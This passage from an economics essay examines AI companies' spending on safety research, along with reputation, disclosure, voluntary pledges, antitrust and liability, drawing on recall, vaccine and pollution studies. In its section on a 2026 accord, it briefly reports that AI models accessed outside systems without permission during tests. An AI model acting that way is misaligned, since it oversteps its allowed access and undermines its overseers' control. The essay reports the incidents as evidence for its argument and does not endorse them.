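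Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety across the whole field, including universities and nonprofits. The estimate adds up rough figures for individual organizations, so it indicates only the field's approximate size.

Publications are easier to count than spending. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used an AI model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Anthropic's share had fallen clearly by the end of 2025, while OpenAI's had risen and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the count doesn't support a firm ranking.

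The decline at Anthropic is surprising for a company with its reputation, but Finke points out that the company may have started to publish more about its products. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also found that the count missed some of Anthropic's safety research, which appears only on a separate alignment blog. Google DeepMind's safety share looks smaller because the company publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its frontier models.

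A more basic objection is that publication counts are a poor guide to how a company divides its research, because frontier developers rarely publish work that would help rivals build better models. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, then publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. If the company published only 2 capability projects, safety's share of publications would rise to 80 percent with no change in the research. Finke suggested that successful results might still come out after about six months, but a reader replied that this seldom happens with work on frontier capabilities.

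They are more useful for showing which safety problems companies study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers from the same three companies into nine approaches, and identified two approaches that researchers elsewhere had begun to explore but that none of the companies' papers covered. A company could therefore devote a respectable share of its research to safety and still leave some safety problems to others.

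### An estimate in dollars

The July percentage can give a rough idea of the money involved. In Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Gan calculates from the company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

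| Step | Amount | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure, third quarter | $10 billion | Rounding up "nearly $10 billion" makes little difference |
| Outside paying customers, 73% | $7.3 billion | The percentage applied in the third quarter, covered infrastructure as well as compute, and was all AI research |
| Safety research, 6% | $438 million | The July week was typical, and compute costs the same in safety research as in other research |

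At that pace, Anthropic would spend about $1.75 billion a year on compute for safety research. The weakest assumption is probably that all compute not used to serve paying customers went to AI research. Some may have served free users of Claude or employees outside research, and some chips may have sat idle. If only half of the $10 billion went to AI research, the estimate for the quarter falls to $300 million. If large training runs lowered the average safety share to 3 percent, the estimate falls to $219 million. If counting some mixed work raised the share to 11 percent, the estimate would rise to about $800 million.

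Denain and Wu add that experiments often use chips less efficiently than final training runs. If Anthropic was measuring the calculations its chips performed rather than the time they ran, safety research could account for more than 6 percent of the cost.

These assumptions are hard to avoid even with the filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, which doesn't separate safety from other uses. In a passage of the filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. With the same percentages, safety research would have cost about $392 million in those six months, less than the estimate for the third quarter alone. A company growing this fast can spend much more on safety without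 raising its safety share.

The estimate leaves out salaries. If Anthropic employed 400 safety researchers at $1 million a year each (both figures are invented), their salaries would add $100 million a quarter, a modest addition to its spending on safety compute. For a team that uses few chips, though, salaries could be the main expense.

Anthropic could afford to spend more. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. The estimated spending on safety compute was about 2.6 percent of that revenue. Drug companies spent 4.6 percent of sales on safety in 2021 by the low estimate, although that figure includes staff. The Anthropic estimate is also far below the $300 billion or more a year that Charles Jones's model usually justifies for an economy the size of the US, but that figure covers everything society might spend to reduce the risk.

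Compute is probably harder for Anthropic to get than money. Elsewhere in the filing that Gan cites, the company told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply. Chips that run safety experiments can't serve customers at the same time, so their full cost to the company, including lost revenue, may be much higher than their price.

If at most 27 percent of the $10 billion went to serving paying customers, each dollar of that compute brought in at least $6 of revenue. At that rate, the compute behind the $438 million estimate could have earned about $2.7 billion. That figure is almost certainly too high, because extra customers would probably pay less, and revenue also depends on the research that made the models worth buying. Still, a manager who counts lost sales as a cost of safety research will see a cost much higher than $438 million, and so has a stronger reason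 to keep the safety share low.

### Money from governments and foundations

Governments and foundations also pay for AI safety research, but most of their published programmes are small compared with these figures. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a research fund, in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million, partly with money from OpenAI. Another British agency, ARIA, set aside £59 million over several years for its Safeguarded AI programme, which began by looking for mathematical ways to guarantee that AI systems stay within safe limits.

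In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, partly funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, said in early 2025 that it expected to award about $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months.

These four programmes total less than $200 million over several years, which is less than half of what Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in three months. The figure leaves out other foundations, other countries and the AI Security Institute's own researchers, so it is not a worldwide total for 2026. But even if the worldwide total for the year were five times as large, it would be only a little more than half of the $1.75 billion annual estimate for Anthropic.

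The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, could change this. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, without saying how much each would get. AI resilience is broader than safety research and could include protecting hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Because the foundation controls OpenAI, its money is also less independent than a government grant.

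A dollar of safety funding may do more good outside a company than inside one, because universities usually publish their findings, which every developer can use. Outside funding can also pay for work that no company has a commercial reason to do. But outside researchers can't easily study safety at the scale of a frontier model. Denain and Wu assume that an H800, an older Nvidia chip, costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At $2 an hour, a $1 million grant would rent about 57 of them for a year and leave nothing for salaries, while $438 million would rent about 100,000 for three months.

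## Whether reputation, disclosure and voluntary pledges are enough

No law sets how much Anthropic must spend on safety research, but it may be spending more than $1 billion a year. Some economists believe that market pressure and concern for reputation already make companies careful enough. If they are right, governments need to do little more than make sure that bad news becomes public.

### What shareholders lose when a product fails

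Economists test this argument with event studies, which compare how a company's share price moves around an announcement with how it usually moves. In principle, the fall in price reflects all the costs investors expect the news to bring the company, from repairs and lawsuits to sales lost years later.

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) applied the method to American drug and car recalls from the 1960s to the early 1980s. Drug companies lost roughly 6 percent of their market value and carmakers about 0.8 percent. The losses were much larger than the cost of destroying the medicine or repairing the cars, and Jarrell and Peltzman thought they probably exceeded all the costs of the defects. On that evidence, the market penalty for unsafe products is severe enough.

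Later studies cast doubt on the result for cars. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little sign that they hurt shareholders. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 large recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed. Share prices fell by 0.64 percent over two days, but gained 1.11 percent about a week later. Bromiley and Marcus acknowledge that the rebound may be a fluke. Clear losses appeared only in 1977 and 1978, when the regulator was enforcing the law vigorously and Chrysler was in financial trouble. Share prices rose after about 40 percent of the recalls, so a manager who watched only a few could conclude that investors didn't care. Stephan, in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, found no significant effect in 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016.

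Share prices often move by more than 1 percent on an ordinary day, so these studies can't rule out a modest penalty. But a modest penalty may not be enough. Bromiley and Marcus worked through the sums for the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. Ford had developed it in 38 months instead of the usual 43, and fixing the tank would have cost $11 to $23 a car. These are their estimates for 1.5 million cars, in 1981 dollars:

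| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the tank | $16.5m | $34.5m |
| Profit from launching earlier | $12.4m | $20.1m |
| Cost of lawsuits | −$23.6m | −$33.6m |
| Gain if there is no recall | $5.3m | $21.0m |
| Direct costs of a recall | $33.8m | $150.8m |

A company that cared only about profit would therefore sell the dangerous car unless it thought the chance of a recall was above about 15 percent, counting only these direct costs. If managers instead judged the cost by the average fall in share prices, a loss of about $27 million for Ford's shareholders, the break-even chance would be 20 percent by the low estimate and almost 80 percent by the high one. Recalls were far from certain even after the regulator had found a defect. From 1981 to 1987, only 7 of its 29 requests for recalls of US vehicles led to any recall.

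The Pinto case also allows a rough comparison between Ford's costs and the harm to others. A federal investigation in 1978 counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. At Jones's value of $10 million per death, or about $2.8 million in 1981 dollars, the deaths alone come to about $76 million. The lawsuits cost less than half of that. The recall may have cost up to twice as much, so a company that was sure of a recall would have fixed the tank, but the incentive failed because a company could reasonably hope to avoid one.

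Companies may put too little effort into quality even when a recall's reputational loss far exceeds the repair bill. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) models buyers who can't see how hard a company works on quality. After a recall, they infer that the company made little effort and pay less for its products until its reputation gradually recovers. Jovanovic fitted the model to makers of transportation equipment, using Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate that a recall costs shareholders twelve times its direct cost. Companies in the model still made so little effort that the market delivered only 26 percent of the best achievable welfare. A recall tax of about 60 percent of a company's average value, with a subsidy to keep companies in business, would correct this. The percentages depend heavily on the model, but a smaller reputational loss would presumably make the shortfall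 worse.

Software companies have faced little legal liability for security flaws, so their losses when flaws are announced come closer to showing the effect of reputation alone. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) studied 147 such announcements and found that the vendor's shares fell by about 0.6 percent on average. The average loss in market value was about $860 million, because the sample included very large companies such as Microsoft. Shares fell more when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready. This is good evidence that investors notice flaws, but Telang and Wattal didn't measure what the flaws cost customers, so we can't tell from their study whether the penalty was large enough.

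More recent work on companies that suffer attacks finds weaker penalties. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers incidents from 2012 to 2022. It found no significant effect across the market as a whole after adjusting for two problems: share prices swing more than usual around such news, and incidents that happen close together aren't independent evidence. *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, by Molitor, examines a breach at a hospitality company that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

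Companies may still change after a failure, whatever happens to their share price. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. But companies also learn from a recall which parts fail, so they may not have improved their cars out of fear for their reputation. Better inspection could also have made the cars more reliable without any new safety research.

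### Making harm public

Reputation can't discourage harm that nobody knows about. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release. The government publishes the figures. The law that created it set no limits on the releases.

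James Hamilton found that when the first figures on chemical releases were published in 1989, the average company in them lost about $4.1 million in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose stock fell most went on to cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industry. Over the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by almost half.

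It is hard to say how much of that decline disclosure caused. Large plants across the country started reporting at the same time, which left no good comparison group, and Congress tightened air pollution laws in 1990. The figures are also the companies' own estimates. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared them with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match a fall in measured pollution. Plants can also drop out of the inventory when they fall below a reporting threshold. Lori Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

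Laws that make companies tell people when their data is stolen offer a better natural experiment, because US states adopted them at different times. Using reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no significant effect. Some or all of the reduction may also have come from the people notified, who could freeze their credit or cancel a card, rather than from companies becoming more careful.

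Publishing software flaws has a clearer effect on companies. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that once a flaw became public, the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. But attackers can also read the announcement, so early publication leaves customers more exposed until the patch arrives. A faster patch also repairs only one known flaw and may involve no research into preventing future ones.

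The best evidence that publicity affects safety research comes from CT scanners, which use X-rays to image the body. In October 2009 US regulators warned that a hospital, later identified as Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, had given 206 patients about eight times the expected dose of radiation. The press covered this and similar accidents extensively. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2021) compared patents and newly cleared products for radiation diagnostic devices with those for other medical devices, before and after the news. They found an increase in patents for technology that reduced the radiation risk, and in new products.

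Galasso and Luo (2023) explain in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* that the change affected the whole industry. Manufacturers with no connection to the accidents also changed their research, and the largest ones did much of this research. One result was software that could build a usable image with up to 80 or 90 percent less radiation. The manufacturers did this even though the accidents were mostly due to hospitals' mistakes in setting up the machines.

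Some of the extra patents could reflect relabelling, since companies had more reason to mention radiation safety after the scandal, but the new products make it unlikely that relabelling explains the whole increase. Conditions for safety research were unusually good, however. The buyers were hospitals, which were willing to pay for safer machines because patients could sue them. Anyone could check a scanner's dose, and a technical solution was feasible. A developer that made its AI model less likely to deceive people would find it much harder to prove the improvement to a customer.

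### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. At first the association required no outside audits and had no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) extended the data to 2001 and tried to account for polluting companies having more reason to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by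 15.9 percent. Pollution at all the plants in their sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

A likely explanation is that members benefited from the programme's good name however they behaved. A company that did little could rely on the others to maintain the industry's reputation. Members that looked responsible may also have felt less pressure from neighbours and regulators.

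In a companion study, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced the number of accidents by about two thirds. The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, so managers have strong reasons to use good advice about preventing one, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If this is right, a voluntary programme can help companies protect themselves but does much less to make them protect other people.

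The association later made outside certification a condition of membership, a requirement that took full effect around 2005. The pollution data in both studies end before then, so they show only how the programme worked without outside checks. Certification mainly confirms that a company has a system for managing its risks, so an auditor could approve the system at a plant that still pollutes heavily. Neither study measured how much safety research members did.

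### Pledges by AI developers

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research. It also formed a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute this.

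Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of its total compute could have been small. As a hypothetical example, suppose the compute it had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and its total compute then tripled every year. Over four years the company would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. The safety team would receive 2 percent of that if the pledge meant 20 units a year, or 0.5 percent if it meant 20 units in total. A pledge therefore needs to state a share of current compute and a schedule, and someone outside the company needs to check it.

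The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, provides for outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

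The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and, as Gan notes, sets no penalties, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord could still improve conduct. It has an auditor, which early Responsible Care lacked, and a board that receives a written warning can't easily claim later that it didn't know. The effect on research is less certain. The four layers set no budget for new safety research, so a company could have working controls and spend almost nothing on it. But nobody yet has a fully reliable way to monitor a model's alignment, so a demanding auditor might push companies to develop better methods.

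How well audits work depends a lot on who does them and who sees the findings. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, and customers and investors can't punish a failure they never hear about. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some people distrust independent safety groups because of close ties to the industry and shared funders.

Recent events also give some reason to doubt that investors will enforce good behaviour. Before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during tests. Yet in the same week, according to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The incidents may have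 lowered these valuations, since nobody can observe what they would have been otherwise. But any reduction still left both companies with plenty of money to continue.

### Whether safety sells

The best commercial reason for optimism is that AI developers sell to businesses, which buy more carefully than the general public. A bank that uses an AI model to handle customers' accounts has security staff who can test it and lawyers who will ask who pays if it goes wrong. At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned". The CT scanner study supports this to some extent, since hospitals wanted safer machines and manufacturers developed them. Tsoy's model likewise predicts that competing businesses will pay for an AI model that makes fewer costly mistakes.

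But business customers pay mainly for the safety that protects them. A bank, for example, gains almost nothing from research that stops the model it uses from helping a stranger make a biological weapon. In the worked example of a $10 billion accident, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm spends $69 million on safety research. If business customers bear another tenth and can judge the product's safety perfectly, the firm spends $139 million, and the chance of an accident falls from 10 to 5 percent. That helps, but the best budget for society is still about $300 million.

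Customers also want better models quickly. Mills points out that OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep improving their models to justify their valuations, and that customers can move to cheaper models with publicly available weights. A customer may choose the safer of two equally capable models but still be unwilling to wait six months for a safer one.

### Joint restraint and antitrust law

A company that would slow down if its rivals did the same needs a way to agree with them, and antitrust law makes that risky. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accused the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks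 about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Executives who each call for a slowdown haven't necessarily agreed to anything, so the subscribers may well lose their suit. The suit can still deter cooperation, because defending it is expensive and lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other. An explicit agreement to slow down would be easier to challenge in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

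Courts have good reason to be suspicious of research agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. If frontier AI developers could agree on how much safety research to do, they might agree to do very little.

Joint research carries less legal risk than a joint slowdown. Under a 1984 law, US courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of the venture avoid the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can usually collect. Developers could therefore probably share the cost and results of much of their safety research without a waiver, which would reduce the spillover problem but would not stop them from racing.

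## What liability does to safety research

Harming people costs a company money through its reputation only if its customers or investors care. Liability lets the victims claim compensation from the company, even if they never bought anything from it. In the economic models this is the most direct remedy for underinvestment, because it raises the share of the harm that the company bears. But a company that expects lawsuits can also drop a product, and then it has no reason to study how to make the product safer.

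The earlier example of a $10 billion accident can produce both results. Suppose the firm would earn $350 million from the product before paying for safety research and damages.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Research if it sells the product | Research plus expected damages | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $161m | $261m | Sells |
| Half | $230m | $330m | Sells |
| All | $300m | $400m | Drops the product |

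As liability grows, the firm's research spending rises from $161 million to $230 million, then falls to zero when the firm drops the product. If only the firm benefits from the product, dropping it is also best for society, because the product would earn $350 million and cost $400 million. But if customers would gain another $200 million beyond what they pay, society loses $150 million when the firm drops it.

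### Liability costs and research budgets

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found a similar rise and fall among large American manufacturers in the 1980s by comparing what firms paid for product liability insurance with their R&D intensity. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised R&D intensity by 15 percent. At very high levels, higher costs were associated with less research. The link was stronger for research on products than on production processes, which makes sense because courts were focusing more on faulty designs.

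The study compared different firms over a short period, so the causation could run the other way. A firm that develops many new products may attract more lawsuits and pay more for insurance. Viscusi accepts in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that causation is hard to establish. The study also measured all R&D, so it can't show how much of the extra research was about safety.

In the same review, Viscusi argues that American liability often works badly because awards are unpredictable and courts are suspicious of new technology. The review cites an analysis by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked state laws limiting liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths from 1981 to 2000, not counting motor accidents. Those laws also protected doctors and other defendants, so the result may have little to do with how companies design products.

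Laws that limit doctors' liability provide a better test of the effect on research. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) studied state caps on the damages patients can win for pain and suffering. Doctors who fear lawsuits may avoid a risky new device, but they may be keener to buy one that makes treatment safer, such as a thin steerable wire for working in narrow arteries. A cap weakens both motives, so it could help or hurt device makers.

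From 1985 to 2005, 25 states introduced or repealed caps on malpractice damages. When a state had a cap, its inventors filed about 14 percent fewer medical device patents, or four fewer a year in a typical state. Most of the decline came after five years. It was much larger in surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, than in dentistry or optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments didn't fall, so a general decline in invention probably doesn't explain the drop.

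Surprisingly, caps on damages in other states had no clear effect on local inventors, even though device makers sell across the country. Galasso and Luo attribute this partly to doctors, who are among the inventors on about a fifth of device patents. A surgeon who worries about lawsuits may notice a hazard and invent a solution. If that explanation is right, the findings will apply less well to products whose users can't help redesign them.

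### Suppliers with little to gain

In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had much more money. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt around that time, and patients sued its suppliers too.

Large chemical companies earned very little from implants. Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 a year selling to an implant maker and faces a 0.1 percent annual chance of $500 million in damages and legal costs (invented figures). Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, so it will stop selling. It can do little to reduce the risk through research, because it neither designs nor tests the implant.

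Many suppliers did withdraw. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of materials reduced implant patents more than any fear of implants among patients did. Patents for the plastics themselves didn't fall, even at DuPont.

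In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. Their estimate doesn't subtract any benefit from having fewer dangerous devices.

They suggest that AI and robotics could have the same problem, since many startups in those fields depend on large suppliers and would go bankrupt if they had to pay for a serious accident. A frontier AI developer resembles DuPont in selling to many kinds of business, a few of them risky, but it can do far more than DuPont could to make the final product safer. Exempting AI developers completely would therefore remove a useful incentive along with the harmful one.

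### What happens during a lawsuit

Once a lawsuit has begun, companies have more reason to develop a safer design, but replacing the old one could help plaintiffs argue that it was defective.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. It covered 37 mass litigations, in which courts group similar cases together. These included 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the firms. The study measured new products by firms' applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

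In product categories that drew lawsuits at some point, a defendant had a 37 percent chance of filing an application in a year without litigation. Litigation typically lasted seven years and reduced that chance by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. Other firms that sold the same kind of device also introduced fewer new products, but their decline was half as large. There was no decline in defendants' other product categories. Applications in the affected categories recovered from about the second year after litigation ended.

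The decline in new products began quickly and stayed about the same until the litigation ended, whether it was long or short. It looks as if companies were waiting for the court, because if they had only needed time to develop safer devices, new products should have started to return during the longer cases. Industry insiders also told the researchers that they worried about redesigns becoming evidence.

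The firms did not slow their patenting, and they appear to have done more safety research. During litigation they were more likely to file patents that mentioned safety or a problem such as a failure, and these patents made up a larger share of their total. Both measures returned to their earlier levels afterwards. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that liability increases safety research, although a company in court also has a reason to describe its inventions as safe.

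Devices introduced during litigation had fewer reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions than earlier devices, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the reports. But the study had no data on how many people used each device. If hospitals bought fewer of the new devices, or used them on healthier patients, reports would have fallen even if the devices were no safer.

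A company with poor products might both attract lawsuits and struggle to develop new products. To test whether the lawsuits themselves affected product development, Galasso and Luo used a gap in what the FDA made public. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the agency's public database of device problems for possible cases. But from 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers report many problems with about 100 kinds of device to a separate, unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports.

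The FDA sees all reported problems with a device, but lawyers see only the public reports. If two devices each have 1,000 reported problems and half the reports on one are hidden, lawyers see only 500 for that device. In the data, public reports made litigation more likely, and additional hidden reports did not. This made it possible to separate differences in litigation that came from what lawyers could see from differences in how many problems the devices had. More litigation still went with fewer new products.

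The second test uses *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that patients generally can't use state law to sue over the design of a device that has passed the FDA's full approval process. Devices that enter the market because they resemble an existing product don't get this protection. After the ruling, litigation over fully approved devices fell relative to other high-risk devices. Litigation over fully approved devices was also no longer linked to fewer new products, perhaps because the remaining lawsuits were mostly about manufacturing faults.

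Both tests support the conclusion that litigation delays new products, but neither reliably shows how large the effect is. Their estimates imply that litigation lowers the chance of an application by between 109 and 353 percentage points, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 100 points. The hidden database may also have affected new products in other ways, for example because doctors who couldn't see the reports had less reason to ask for a better device.

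A delay of several years is serious for safety research because a discovery protects nobody until a company uses it. Galasso and Luo suggest that shorter litigation would bring new products back sooner. A rule that stops plaintiffs from using a redesign as evidence would also help, and American courts already apply such rules to some extent.

### Vaccines before and after 1986

Vaccines are the best-known case of liability driving companies out of a market. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that lawsuits against three makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984. By 1986 only two companies made that vaccine, and the polio vaccine and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella each had only one maker. Viscusi blames liability for driving out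 ten of the thirteen makers of childhood vaccines, though Kim and colleagues also mention rising production costs and a small market.

Society loses a lot when a company stops selling a vaccine, because vaccination also protects people who don't get the vaccine. The company can't charge those people. If the company has to pay for all the injuries the vaccine causes but earns only part of the benefit, it may abandon a vaccine that is well worth having.

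In 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines and gave the makers broad protection from lawsuits. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. The price of one company's combined vaccine had reached $11.40 in 1986 and later fell to $5.41, plus a tax of $4.56. A company representative told a meeting that the price fell because of the fund and fewer lawsuits, according to Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter.

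It is less clear whether the law increased research. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, counted new clinical trials for each vaccine from 1983 to 1999. These are the averages per year:

| Vaccine | 1983–1986 | 1987–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Polio | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.2 |
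| Average for 26 diseases outside the policies | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The annual number of trials rose by an average of 1.1 for each of the four protected vaccines, compared with about 0.3 for the other diseases. A simple difference-in-differences gives about 0.8 extra trials a year for each protected vaccine. But trials roughly quadrupled in both groups. If both would have grown by the same percentage without the law, the law had no effect. The first two rows also overlap, because a trial of a combined vaccine counts in both.

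Finkelstein concluded that trials rose about 2.5-fold, and this result held up in many checks. But the estimate combines the effects of the 1986 law with those of two policies that increased demand for other vaccines. It also applies only to clinical trials, since the policies had no clear effect on patents or preclinical work. Kim and colleagues examined the 1986 law separately and found that companies distributed about 4 million more doses a year of each protected vaccine, but they found no statistically significant increase in trials. The law probably helped keep vaccines on the market, but the evidence that it led to more research is weak.

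The whooping cough vaccine is a difficult case for the view that more liability always means more safety research. The old vaccine often caused fevers. Companies tested a gentler one, which American regulators first approved in 1991, after the law had reduced liability. The prospect of lawsuits may have started some of this work, but Japan had been using such a vaccine since 1981, so the science was available anyway.

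### Firms that cannot pay

Researchers have tested the theory of judgment-proof firms mostly with pollution and oil wells, where they can measure harm and precautions but not research.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) studied a 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling added the most protection in parts of the country where courts had previously held parents liable more readily. Akey and Appel compared plants there with plants elsewhere and found that the added protection raised subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The plants invested less in equipment and methods that reduce pollution, and they didn't produce more.

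This is good evidence that companies respond to limits on what they can lose. The parent companies still had plenty of money, but victims could no longer legally claim it. A large AI company could get similar protection by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the parent were also legally liable.

Judson Boomhower (2019) examined the opposite kind of change, a Texas rule from the early 2000s that made all oil and gas operators buy a bond. The bond is a financial company's guarantee to pay for cleanup, up to a limit, if the operator doesn't. When a well stops producing, its owner should plug it so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater, but a bankrupt owner leaves that job to the public. Operators with poor records or few assets pay more for a bond.

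About 6 percent of producers left the market almost immediately. They were mostly small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Among the smallest 80 percent of the firms that stayed, oil production fell by about 4 percent on average. Groundwater contamination and other environmental problems declined sharply.

In this case, it was mostly good that liability drove firms out, because some had been profitable only while other people paid for the damage they caused. The same number of firms leaving the vaccine industry would have been a worse sign, because each vaccine greatly benefited people who didn't buy it.

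Liability can also move dangerous work to firms that can't pay for an accident. Anna Alberini and David Austin compared toxic spills across US states that introduced strict liability for pollution at different times. They found no consistent decline in spills. Small firms seemed to account for more of the spills in states with strict liability, and a likely reason is that larger firms left risky work to them. A law requiring every firm to carry insurance or a bond makes this shift harder, but only if someone checks that the amount is large enough.

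### Software

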